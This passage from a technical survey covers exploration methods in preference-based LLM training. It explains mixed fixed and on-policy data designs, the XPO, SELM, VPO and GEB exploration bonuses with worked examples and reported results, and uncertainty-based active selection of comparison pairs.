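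Song and colleagues show that moving probability to responses outside the dataset can be desirable if the dataset contains only mediocre responses and the model can generalise from them. Suppose the reference model cites no source in 60% of its answers, one source in 39% and two in 1%, and every pair favours one source over none. If the policy generalises by multiplying an answer's relative probability by $e^6$ for each source, it cites two sources 91% of the time. Answers with one source fall to 9%, even though they were the chosen ones. This is an improvement if the judge prefers more sources, but a mistake if one is enough.

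HyPO cannot tell the difference, since nobody labels its fresh samples. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model in either case.

### Designing the fixed half of the data

An existing dataset covers only what its creators happened to collect. Kim and colleagues instead ask which responses to include in a fixed dataset so that on-policy training no longer depends on the starting model's coverage. They draw on optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing which measurements to take.

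As in their convergence theorem for on-policy DPO, each response has a vector of $d$ fixed features. For a given prompt, let $\bar\phi$ be the average features under a sampling distribution and $V$ their covariance matrix. The uncertainty about a response is then proportional to

$$\big(\phi(y) - \bar\phi\big)^\top V^{-1} \big(\phi(y) - \bar\phi\big).$$

A G-optimal design is the sampling distribution that minimises the largest of these values over all possible responses. This minimum equals $d$.

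If the only feature is whether an answer includes a worked example, and the current model includes one in 1% of its answers, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and the value for an answer with an example is 0.99²/0.0099 = 99. The optimal design includes an example in half of the answers, so the variance is 0.25 and the value is 0.5²/0.25 = 1, which equals the number of features.

When there are several prompts, a second design determines how often to sample each one, because responses to some prompts can differ in more informative ways. Kim and colleagues prove that the maximum for the combined design is at most $d^2$, but leave open whether it could be closer to $d$.

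Their algorithm draws half of its data from this design and half from the current model, and runs only two rounds of DPO. In the example, the feature's variance is at least 13 times as large under the mixture as under the current model alone. The first round therefore gives a reasonable estimate in every direction, including those where the starting model's responses hardly vary. The updated policy then has good coverage, and its own samples make the second estimate precise.

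If $\beta$ is of the order of $1/R$ and the target error $\varepsilon$ is at most of the order of $1/d$, the number of pairs needed per round is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$n \gtrsim \frac{d R^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With ten features, a radius $R$ of 5 and a target error of 0.1, this is 25,000 pairs per round, regardless of the coverage constant. If that constant were a million, ordinary on-policy DPO would need batches of about a million pairs before its guarantee applied, while the mixed sampler would still need 25,000. However, the two guarantees use different measures of error, and the mixed sampler's gives less weight to feature directions in which the ideal policy's responses vary little.

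The design is also more practical than the exploring policy of Xiong and colleagues, which changes every round and needs more rounds as the number of features grows. Since the design never changes, a developer could generate that half of the responses before training starts.

The main obstacle is computing the design. The algorithm has to solve a separate problem for every prompt, each over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible responses of 20 tokens, too many to list. Kim and colleagues note that standard optimisation methods can find approximate designs efficiently, but they leave open how to avoid solving a problem for every prompt. The features would also have to stay fixed while the network changes.

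Even a computable design could choose poor text, because it selects responses for their features, not their quality. A developer could restrict it to candidates from several existing models, but the guarantee would then cover only the directions in which those candidates differ.

### How much old data to keep

Kim and colleagues' even split comes from a theorem about a specially designed dataset, so it is not a general recommendation. The best dataset in the study by He and colleagues was also half on-policy, but each pair contained one on-policy response and one from another source. Sun and colleagues switched completely between sources and left gradual mixing for future work.

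Training recipes also change the mixture without setting an explicit ratio. Dong and colleagues keep all earlier pairs, so about two-thirds of the data in their third round come from earlier versions of the model. Meta's Llama 3 recipe, by contrast, keeps only the latest batches. According to Sun and colleagues, the openly released Qwen3 models go through an off-policy phase and then an on-policy one, but with supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs.

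*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) adds an adjustable number of pairs, $\gamma$, from a fixed dataset to the online pairs that XPO collects. This method is different from HyPO, despite the similar name. With $\gamma = 0$, it is identical to XPO and leaves the existing data unused. If $\gamma$ is too large, the old data dominate the loss and can hinder exploration.

The right amount of old data therefore depends on how many new pairs the developer can label. With 10,000 old pairs and one new pair per round, new pairs make up 9% of the data after 1,000 rounds and half after 10,000. A developer who can label only 1,000 new pairs would need to cut the old data to 1,000 pairs to end with an even split.

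## Rewarding exploration in the training loss

Other models and old datasets help only if they already contain good responses. An exploration bonus needs no such source, because it moves the current model towards responses that the existing comparisons give little information about. In one week of May 2024, three groups independently published nearly the same bonus. Xie and colleagues introduced XPO, *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SELM, and *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPO.

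### From optimism to one extra term

All three methods use optimism, which means acting as if uncertain options were as good as the data allow. If the optimistic guess is right, the learner gets a high reward, and if not, the next comparison reveals the mistake.

For a reward function $r$, let $J^*(r)$ be the highest value of the penalised objective that any policy could reach if $r$ were the true reward. Ordinary training looks for the reward that fits the comparisons best. An optimistic learner instead minimises

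$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r) - \alpha\, J^*(r),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Among rewards that fit about equally well, this favours the one under which a policy could do best.

As written, the problem has no solution. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged and raises $J^*$ by 10. The learner could raise $J^*$ without limit and never change its policy. Mei and colleagues prevent this by fixing a calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ and considering only rewards whose average over responses from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is zero.

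Let $\pi_r$ be the ideal policy for $r$. In DPO's formula for the reward, $r = \beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, the average of the last term over prompts is exactly $J^*(r)$. Averaging both sides over responses from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ makes the left side zero, which leaves

$$J^*(r) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

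The reference model does not change during training, so only $\log \pi_r$ matters. In terms of the policy, the optimistic loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

Optimism amounts to making the calibration policy's responses less likely. If the calibration policy is the reference model, $J^*(r)$ equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_r)$, which measures how much the ideal policy could improve on the reference model's average response.

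The three-response example from the discussion of HyPO shows the effect. The reference model produces A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%, and the data compare only A with B. The table gives the rewards that two policies imply when $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model's average reward is zero.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Implied rewards (A, B, C) | $J^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 66.6%, 33.3%, 0.1% | 0.035, −0.035, 0.006 | 0.006 |
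| 4%, 2%, 94% | 0.034, −0.036, 0.971 | 0.286 |

The DPO loss is the same for both policies. HyPO's penalty favours the first, and the exploration term favours the second, which treats C as an excellent untried response. No comparison shows whether C is good, but a learner that adopts the second policy will produce C in most of its next samples, and the judge can then evaluate it.

Nothing in this example stops the second policy at 94%. If A and B become rarer in the same proportion, the DPO loss stays constant and the exploration term keeps falling. Only comparisons involving C can stop this. Suppose C loses a share $q$ of its comparisons with A. Once C dominates the policy, each further drop of 1 in the log-probability of A adds about $\beta$ to the loss on every comparison that C lost. These comparisons can stop the shift towards C only if the bonus is weaker than $q\beta$ per comparison.

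### XPO step by step

XPO turns this into a small change to online DPO:

1. Start from the reference model, with no comparisons.
2. For a new prompt, sample one response $y_t$ from the current policy and one response $\tilde y_t$ from the reference model.
3. Have the judge compare them, and add the pair to the dataset.
4. Refit the policy to all the pairs so far by minimising

$$\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\, \text{pair } i).$$

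5. After $T$ rounds, return whichever of the policies does best on validation data.

Here $\alpha$ already includes the factor $\beta$. The first sum lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, whether they won or lost. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and an implicit margin of 0, DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, each with a weight of 0.05. If $\alpha$ is 0.005, a reference response that wins is raised with a weight of 0.045, and one that loses is lowered with a weight of 0.055.

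In Xie and colleagues' two-response example, the exploration term is enough to keep the learner from getting stuck where online DPO does. Even if the first pair contains the worse response twice, the term makes that response less likely. Since there are only two responses, the better one must become more likely, and the learner can find it in the second round.

An identity in Xie and colleagues' proof explains why the second response comes from the reference model. Let $m_\pi(y, \tilde y)$ be the implicit margin of $y$ over $\tilde y$. For any policy $\pi$, the shortfall from the ideal policy is

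$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big[\log \pi(\tilde y) - \log \pi^*(\tilde y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\, \tilde y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big[m_\pi(y,\tilde y) - \big(r(y) - r(\tilde y)\big)\big].$$

The exploration term reduces the first average. The second is the average error in the implicit margin on pairs with one response from the policy and one from the reference model. XPO collects pairs of this kind, and the DPO loss reduces the error on them.

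Xie and colleagues report that if both responses come from the current policy, the algorithm can fail to explore at small $\beta$ even when the reference model has good coverage. Other choices for the second response also work in theory, including sampling it from any fixed policy or from one picked at random from all the policies so far.

### What the guarantee requires

Xie and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the returned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

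$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (V + R)\, e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C_\Pi \,\log(|\Pi|\,T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

Here $R$ is the range of the rewards and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. The constant $V$ limits how far these policies can differ from the reference model, because every log-ratio to that model must lie between $-V/\beta$ and $V/\beta$. This condition rules out the runaway behaviour in the three-response example.

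The remaining quantity, $C_\Pi$, is the coverability of the policy class. For a single prompt, it is the sum over all responses of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives that response. Coverability does not depend on the reference model, unlike the coverage coefficient of Foster and colleagues. In the two-response example, coverability is at most 2, while the coverage coefficient is 268,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

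Coverability can still be very large. If the class contains every possible policy over 1,000 unrelated responses, coverability is 1,000, and XPO may have to try nearly all of the responses. The number of possible text responses grows exponentially with length, so the guarantee is useful only if the policies in the class have a lot in common.

The bound's main strength is that no factor grows exponentially as $\beta$ falls, but its numerical values are loose. If the theorem's unstated constant is 1, and there are 100 candidate policies and a 5% risk of failure, the bound gives about 120 million rounds for XPO to come within 1/8 of the optimum in the two-response example, at any small $\beta$. The lower bound for online DPO exceeds this only when $\beta$ is below about 0.0065, and reaches 36 billion rounds at 0.005.

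The proof also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy class contains the ideal policy, and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. The last assumption is hard to meet. Xie and colleagues point out that the exploration term makes the loss non-convex even for simple policies, and they expect the minimum to become harder to find as $\beta$ approaches zero, where exploration is most valuable.

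Another weakness is the dependence on the reward range $R$. The error grows with a factor of $e^{2R}$, so the number of pairs needed grows with its square, $e^{4R}$. That squared factor is about 55 for a range of 1, 163,000 for a range of 3 and 485 million for a range of 5. Xie and colleagues attribute this growth to the Bradley-Terry model. When one response's reward is higher by 5, the worse response wins less than 1% of comparisons, so the labels give very little information about the exact size of the gap.

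Chen and colleagues designed SE-POPO in 2025 to avoid this exponential scaling by basing exploration on preferences instead of rewards. As Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, describe it, the method adds a term built from

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

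Increasing this quantity lowers the probability of reference responses, as in XPO. Li and colleagues print a sign that would make training decrease it, possibly by mistake. The quantity cannot exceed 1, so its gradient with respect to a response's log-probability shrinks as the response becomes rarer. At $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient for a response whose log-ratio has fallen to −20 is 42% of its initial size. In XPO, the corresponding gradient stays constant.

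### XPO in practice

The May 2024 preprint of XPO includes one experiment on a language model. Xie and colleagues took the starting model, prompts and three-round schedule from Dong and colleagues, but generated only two responses per prompt. They compared XPO with the same pipeline at $\alpha = 0$.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1% | 9.4 | 73.5% |
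| DPO, round 1 | 23.3% | 19.2 | 77.8% |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.1% | 18.7 | 76.6% |
| DPO, round 2 | 23.7% | 20.1 | 72.1% |
| XPO, round 2 | 24.7% | 23.2 | 75.5% |
| DPO, round 3 | 27.3% | 24.9 | 72.9% |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4% | 27.2 | 76.0% |

After three rounds, XPO was ahead by 2.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 on Arena-Hard. Xie and colleagues caution that a different random seed can move these win rates by 3 or 4 points, and they ran no repeats, so the difference could be due to chance. In the version they published in 2025, they describe the paper's focus as purely theoretical and omit the experiment from the main text.

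They also note that XPO came close to Dong and colleagues' final model, which used four times as many generated responses and scored 31.7% and 23.1. However, the DPO run without a bonus had already outscored that model on Arena-Hard, so exploration cannot fully explain why fewer responses were enough.

### How SELM and VPO differ

Zhang and colleagues deal with the free constant by scoring each response relative to one from the reference model. Their bonus is

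$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\, y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Any constant added to the rewards cancels in the difference. Substituting the ideal policy gives the same loss as VPO with the reference model as the calibration policy.

In practice, SELM differs further from XPO. It splits UltraFeedback into three parts, one per round. For each prompt, the current model writes one response, which the reward model PairRM ranks together with the dataset's original chosen and rejected responses. Training uses the best and worst of the three. After each round, the trained model becomes the new reference model, so the exploration term lowers the probability of what the model wrote at the start of the round, whereas XPO's term always lowers the probability of responses from the original fine-tuned model.

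Zhang and colleagues argue that the term steers the policy towards responses with a high implicit reward, but any such preference has to come from the DPO part of the loss. They rewrite the term's gradient as an average over the policy's own responses, each weighted by $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. The largest weights go to responses that training has made less likely than they were under the reference model. But the policy samples those responses less often, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the total downward push on a response depends only on its probability under the reference model.

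VPO, by contrast, samples both responses from the current policy. Mei and colleagues prove a guarantee for rewards that are linear in $d$ fixed features, with weights of length at most $C$. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall is at most of the order of

$$e^{2C + C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa\, d\, T},$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest ratio between the calibration policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. The growth with $\sqrt{T}$ matches standard results for optimistic learners. The factor $e^{C/\beta}$ is the problem. With $C = 1$, it is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and $10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.01$, so this theorem does not show that VPO escapes the exponential delay of passive exploration.

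| | XPO | SELM | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the pair | Current model and reference model | Best and worst of one fresh and two dataset responses | Current model for both |
| Responses the bonus makes less likely | The fixed reference model's | The previous round's model's | The calibration policy's |
| Guarantee | No exponential factor in $1/\beta$ | Added in a later version, following XPO's proof | Linear rewards, factor $e^{C/\beta}$ |
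| Reported gain on AlpacaEval 2 | 2.0 points over iterative DPO | 16.2 points (Zephyr-7B) and 11.8 points (Llama-3-8B) over the starting models | – |

The gains in the last row are not comparable. SELM's figures show the total gain from three rounds of training. In the XPO experiment, iterative DPO without a bonus accounted for 18 of the 20 points gained over the starting model. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, one round of ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback's own pairs added 12.7 points to Zephyr. Zhang and colleagues also report that SELM won more often than iterative DPO in direct comparisons.

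Mei and colleagues tested exploration most directly on small artificial problems. In one, a policy chose among ten responses with random rewards between 0 and 1. Averaged over 50 runs, VPO lost slightly more reward than its baseline in the first 100 rounds and less in the long run. But the reference policy gave every response a probability of at least 4%, so no response was hard to discover. Mei and colleagues also report improvements over their baselines on summarisation with a language model.

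Reversing the sign of the extra term turns the method into VPO for offline training. Offline training collects no new comparisons that could correct an optimistic mistake, so Mei and colleagues favour the less promising of two rewards that fit the data equally well. The reversed term raises the probability of the calibration policy's responses. If those are the dataset's chosen responses, the term resembles the supervised term that some recipes add to DPO to stop the probability of good responses from falling.

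### The objection that the bonus is constant

Li and colleagues argue that the theory behind these bonuses fails. They consider a learner that adds $J^*(r)$ to the reward-fitting objective and prove that it ends up with the same policies as a learner without a bonus. The proof has three steps:

1. Under the usual KL penalty, $J^*(r) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$ for each prompt.
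2. DPO represents the reward by the policy's log-ratio, so replace $r(x,y)$ with $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$.
3. The expression becomes $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$. The average equals the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

The bonus is therefore zero for every policy, and only the DPO loss remains.

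For other penalties, Li and colleagues reach a worse conclusion. They replace the KL divergence with $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(u)]$, where $u = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and

$$f(u) = \frac{u^a - a u - (1-a)}{a(a-1)}.$$

As $a$ approaches 1, this becomes the usual KL divergence. With $a = 0.5$ it is the Hellinger distance up to scale, and as $a$ approaches 0 it becomes the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. The bonus pushes up the probability of each response with strength $(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)^{1-a}$. Suppose the current policy generates each of two responses 1% of the time, while the reference model generates the first 10% of the time and the second 0.1%. With $a = 0$, the strength is 10 for the first response and 0.1 for the second. The bonus therefore favours responses that the reference model is already likely to generate, and it is largest when the policy equals the reference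 model.

The second step of the proof is the weak point. It replaces the reward with the policy's log-ratio, but the reward equals the log-ratio plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the value that $J^*$ measures. The replacement therefore sets that value to zero before the third step computes it. DPO can drop this term because its loss uses only differences between rewards, but $J^*$ depends on it. In the three-response example, the second step would turn both 0.006 and 0.286 into 0.

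The lemma is correct if the bonus's constant is fixed in this way, as Li and colleagues do. If the constant is left free, the objective has no minimum. But neither case matches the three methods as their papers state them. SELM subtracts the reference model's reward, VPO allows only rewards with a calibrated average, and XPO includes the log-probability of the reference samples directly in the loss.

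In their appendix, Li and colleagues acknowledge that SELM's modified bonus leaves a log-probability term after the cancellation. They also show that the terms the three methods actually use fit their own framework for valid bonuses. Their remaining objection to VPO is that its implementation replaces the calibration policy with rejected responses, whose average reward need not be zero. This objection is only partly right, because we can always shift the true reward so that its average over any fixed policy is zero. But VPO's theorem requires a fixed policy, and rejected responses do not come from one, because they depend on the judge's decisions and change as the policy improves.

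The same correction changes the result for the other penalties. If the reference model's average reward is fixed at zero, the bonus becomes

$$J^*(r) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(1) - f(u) - f'(u)(1-u)\big].$$

The expression in brackets is a convex function's value at 1 minus the value there of its tangent at $u$, so it is never negative. The bonus is zero only when the policy equals the reference model, and it grows as the policy moves away. In the example with $a = 0$, the push is now −90 on the response with high probability under the reference model and +0.09 on the one with low probability. The failure comes from how the proof fixes the constant, and choosing another penalty does not by itself rule out optimism.

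### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues define optimism by a condition on the bonus: its upward push on a response must be stronger if earlier policies wrote that response less often. In practice they let the reference model stand in for all the earlier policies. Their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) meets the condition by making the reward inside the bonus depend on the reference model's probabilities. Under the usual KL penalty, it reduces to

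$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u(\pi(y \mid x))\big],$$

where $u$ is a decreasing function of the policy's probability that stays above 1. They tested three versions, which amount to rewarding $-\pi$, $1/\pi$ and $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$. With $u = 1 - \log \pi$, the bonus is the one in XPO and SELM.

These functions are hard to apply to the probability of a whole response. At 0.7 nats per token, a response of 400 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-122}$, so $-\pi$ has almost no gradient and $1/\pi$ is about $10^{122}$. In one experiment, the coefficients of the three versions were 50, 0.05 and 0.000005, which could not compensate for factors of this size, so the code presumably uses a rescaled probability.

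Li and colleagues also compute the bonus only on rejected responses, so that it does not lower the probability of chosen ones. The bonus therefore acts as an extra penalty on rejected responses, which could improve training without leading the model to anything new.

The GEB paper compares GEB with the earlier methods over three rounds, using the same algorithm, prompts and reward model throughout. The comparison is also an independent rerun of XPO, SELM and VPO. The table gives win rates against the starting model on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, under the usual KL penalty.

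| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, $-\pi$ | 81.0% | 74.3% |
| GEB, $1/\pi$ | 80.0% | 74.8% |
| GEB, $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ | 79.7% | 75.0% |

Every version of GEB beat iterative DPO on both models, by 1.2 to 2.6 points, but none of the three earlier methods did. SELM and XPO slightly raised the average reward on both models in the rerun, so they may have an effect, but any effect is small at this scale. In Nan and colleagues' 2026 experiments, XPO scored 5 points lower than INPO, which has no exploration bonus, but the two methods also differed in their losses and in how they chose pairs.

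On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3 scored 25.7% with iterative DPO and 28.3%, 26.1% and 24.9% with the three versions of GEB. The largest gain is less than two standard errors.

As evidence of exploration, Li and colleagues show that GEB's final policies sample more responses that have a low probability under the reference model. But the wording was about as varied as with DPO. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.270 with DPO and between 0.269 and 0.274 with GEB, so a policy can move away from its reference model without producing more varied responses.

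A test on hard mathematics problems gave clearer results. Li and colleagues started with 17,000 problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, leaving 12,000 that the model rarely solves. They trained the model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, then measured how many test problems it could solve within 16 attempts.

| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
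|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8% | 57.8% | 23.2% |
| GEB, $-\pi$ | 92.8% | 64.6% | 28.2% |
| GEB, $1/\pi$ | 93.0% | 65.8% | 29.5% |
| GEB, $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ | 92.8% | 64.6% | 29.4% |

The gain of 7 to 8 points on OlympiadBench matters because it is in success within many attempts, which DIVE did not consistently improve. It suggests that the bonus helped the model reach answers it would otherwise have missed. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 5 or 6 points there is fewer than two problems. Li and colleagues did not include XPO, SELM or VPO in this test, so the results support using some bonus on hard problems with checkable answers but do not show that GEB's form is better than the original.

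The strength of the bonus also needs tuning. Results were stable when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth the size of the main loss. A larger bonus interfered with learning the preferences, and a smaller one gave the same results as ordinary training.

### Bonuses that count

*Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes XPO and VPO as methods that make poorly covered responses more likely. The bonuses in XPO and VPO do this only indirectly, by lowering the probability of responses from a fixed policy. Where the freed probability goes depends on the comparisons and the network's generalisation. For example, if the reference model produces a response once in a thousand samples, XPO's bonus treats that response the same way whether the learner has already tried it 500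 times or never. Only the accumulated comparisons in the DPO loss distinguish the two cases.

A count-based bonus makes that distinction explicit because it shrinks each time the learner tries a response. The information gain of Xiong and colleagues similarly shrinks for a feature that past pairs have tested. In 2025, Bai and colleagues introduced Count-based Online Preference Optimization (COPO), which applies a count-based bonus to preference training.

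Exact counts are useless for long responses because a model almost never writes the same 400 tokens twice, so nearly every count would be zero. A practical bonus must count similar responses together. If the groups are too broad, one bad attempt at an unusual approach lowers the bonus for every other attempt at it, but a reworded copy of an ordinary answer gets the full bonus when the groups are too narrow.

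## Using uncertainty to decide which pairs to label

A count-based bonus requires a rule for which responses are similar enough to count together. In a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, the model's features determine this similarity, because training on one response also lowers the estimated uncertainty for others with similar features. Developers can use these estimates without changing the training loss. They generate several candidates for each prompt, identify the most useful comparison and ask the judge only about that pair. This method, called active selection, aims to reach the same quality with fewer labels.

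### Missing data and noisy labels

A predicted win rate of 50% can have two causes. The responses may be equally good, so the judge's choice is random (aleatoric uncertainty), or the model may have too little data to tell which response is better (epistemic uncertainty). Collecting more labels reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

To separate the two, developers can train several versions of a reward model that all fit the existing comparisons. Suppose every version predicts 50% for one pair, while for another pair half of them predict 95% and half predict 5%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs. The expected information from a label is

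$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the win rate that version $k$ predicts, $\bar p$ is the average and $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no label. This is 0 bits for the first pair and 0.71 bits for the second, where a label would count strongly against half of the versions.

If DPO's implicit margin for a pair is 0, the policy may have learned that the two responses are equally good, or it may have learned nothing about either, and we can't tell which from the margin.

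### How a reward model estimates its uncertainty

The simplest method is an ensemble. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) freezes a reward model with 4 billion parameters and attaches 20 small networks, called heads, to its last layer. Each head computes its own reward from the same internal representation of a response. The mean of the 20 rewards is the estimate, and their standard deviation is the epistemic uncertainty. The large model processes each response only once, so the heads add little computation.

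The heads learn from the same comparisons, so ordinary training could lead them all to the same answer. To prevent this, each head starts from different random weights and pays a penalty for moving away from them. For head $k$, with weights $w_k$ and starting weights $w_k^0$, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_k(y_w)-r_k(y_l)\big) + \gamma\big(r_k(y_w)+r_k(y_l)\big)^2 + \zeta\,\|w_k-w_k^0\|^2.$$

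The middle term keeps the rewards centred on zero. Without it, a constant added to all of one head's rewards would look like disagreement between the heads.

An epistemic neural network generalises this idea. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward $r(x,y \mid z)$ that depends on a random input $z$. Each value of $z$ gives a complete reward function, and the spread of rewards across values of $z$ measures the uncertainty. In an ensemble, $z$ is the index of the head.

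A Bayesian last layer replaces the heads with a probability distribution over the weights of one linear layer. If the weights have covariance $S$ and two responses differ by $d$ in their features, the variance of their reward difference is $d^\top S\, d$. A standard approximation for Bradley-Terry labels is

$$S^{-1} = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{past pairs}} p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted win rate for past pair $i$. The weight $p_i(1-p_i)$ is the slope of the sigmoid again, so obvious comparisons remove little uncertainty. Apart from these weights and a scaling factor, this is the matrix behind the linear information gain of Xiong and colleagues.

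None of these methods can detect what frozen features leave out. If the features do not distinguish a valid proof from a flawed one, all 20 heads can predict the same wrong reward.

### One prompt and four candidates

Suppose a reward model gives these estimates for four responses to one prompt, with bounds one standard deviation either side of the mean:

| Candidate | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
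|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| C | −1.0 | 1.6 | −2.6 | 0.6 |
| D | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

An upper-confidence-bound rule ranks the candidates by their upper bounds. B comes first and A second, although A has the higher mean.

Thompson sampling draws a random plausible reward for each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest draw. If the draws are uniform between the bounds, as in Melikidze and colleagues' implementation, it picks A 75% of the time and B 25%. It never picks C or D, because their upper bounds are below A's lower bound. Double Thompson sampling chooses a second response by redrawing until a different candidate wins, so here it always compares A with B.

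The maximum-information rule, infomax, selects the pair with the widest range of plausible win rates. The chance that C beats D could be from 17% to 93%, a wider range than for A against B (33% to 82%) or A against D (94% to 99%). Infomax therefore selects C and D, even though A is almost certainly better than both.

Melikidze and colleagues add two rules for finding pairs with a large plausible difference in quality. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a quality score for each response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB selects the pair with the largest gap between one response's upper bound and the other's lower bound.

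| Rule | Pair | Gap between the means |
|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest mean | A and D | 3.5 |
| Two highest upper bounds | A and B | 0.4 |
| Double Thompson sampling | A and B | 0.4 |
| Infomax | C and D | 0.5 |
| DRTS | A and D (49%), A and C (26%), B and D (16%), B and C (9%) | 3.2 on average |
| DeltaUCB | B and C | 2.6 |

DeltaUCB selects B and C because they have the largest plausible gap (5.0), even though A and D have the most extreme means. B could be slightly better than A, and C could be much worse than D.

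Infomax can choose a poor pair when each candidate's score is bounded separately. Suppose a fifth candidate is a reworded copy of C with the same mean and standard deviation. The bounds then allow a win rate between 4% and 96%, so infomax would select C and its copy, although every head would score the two almost equally. Dwaracherla and colleagues avoid this by calculating the win rate under each value of $z$ and then measuring how much it varies.

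### Early experiments with Thompson sampling

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested these ideas with Gemini Nano, a small Google model. For each prompt, it generated 100 candidate responses, and a selection rule chose two. A simulated rater, built on the much larger Gemini Pro, gave noisy Bradley-Terry labels in batches of 32. After each batch, the reward model trained on the most recent comparisons, up to 3,200.

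Double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with far fewer labels than passive exploration. It also beat infomax and the best rule that used a reward model without uncertainty estimates. Dwaracherla and colleagues say infomax did worse because it can request labels for responses that earlier feedback has already shown to be poor.

Gemini Nano's weights never changed. At test time, it generated 100 new responses and returned the one that the reward model scored highest, so the experiment measured how well the reward model learned from the labels to pick the best of 100. Answers that Gemini Nano rarely writes were unlikely to be among them.

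In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) also updated the policy during data collection. Their agent, SEA, combines Thompson sampling from an epistemic reward model with online preference optimisation. They tested it on summarisation, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses.

SEA reached higher win rates than passive online training at all three sizes. It also needed fewer labels than XPO and Active Preference Learning (APL), which selects pairs by their implicit margin. But SEA changes more than the selection rule. Liu and colleagues liken it to Dyna, a classical design in which an agent learns from both real experience and experience simulated by its own model. The comparison with XPO and APL therefore does not isolate the effect of pair selection.

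### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues compared selection rules on a much more varied pool of responses. Their pipeline processes about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts in batches of 64:

1. Thirty open models from 12 families, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, each write a response to every prompt.
2. The 20-head ensemble estimates each response's reward and uncertainty.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
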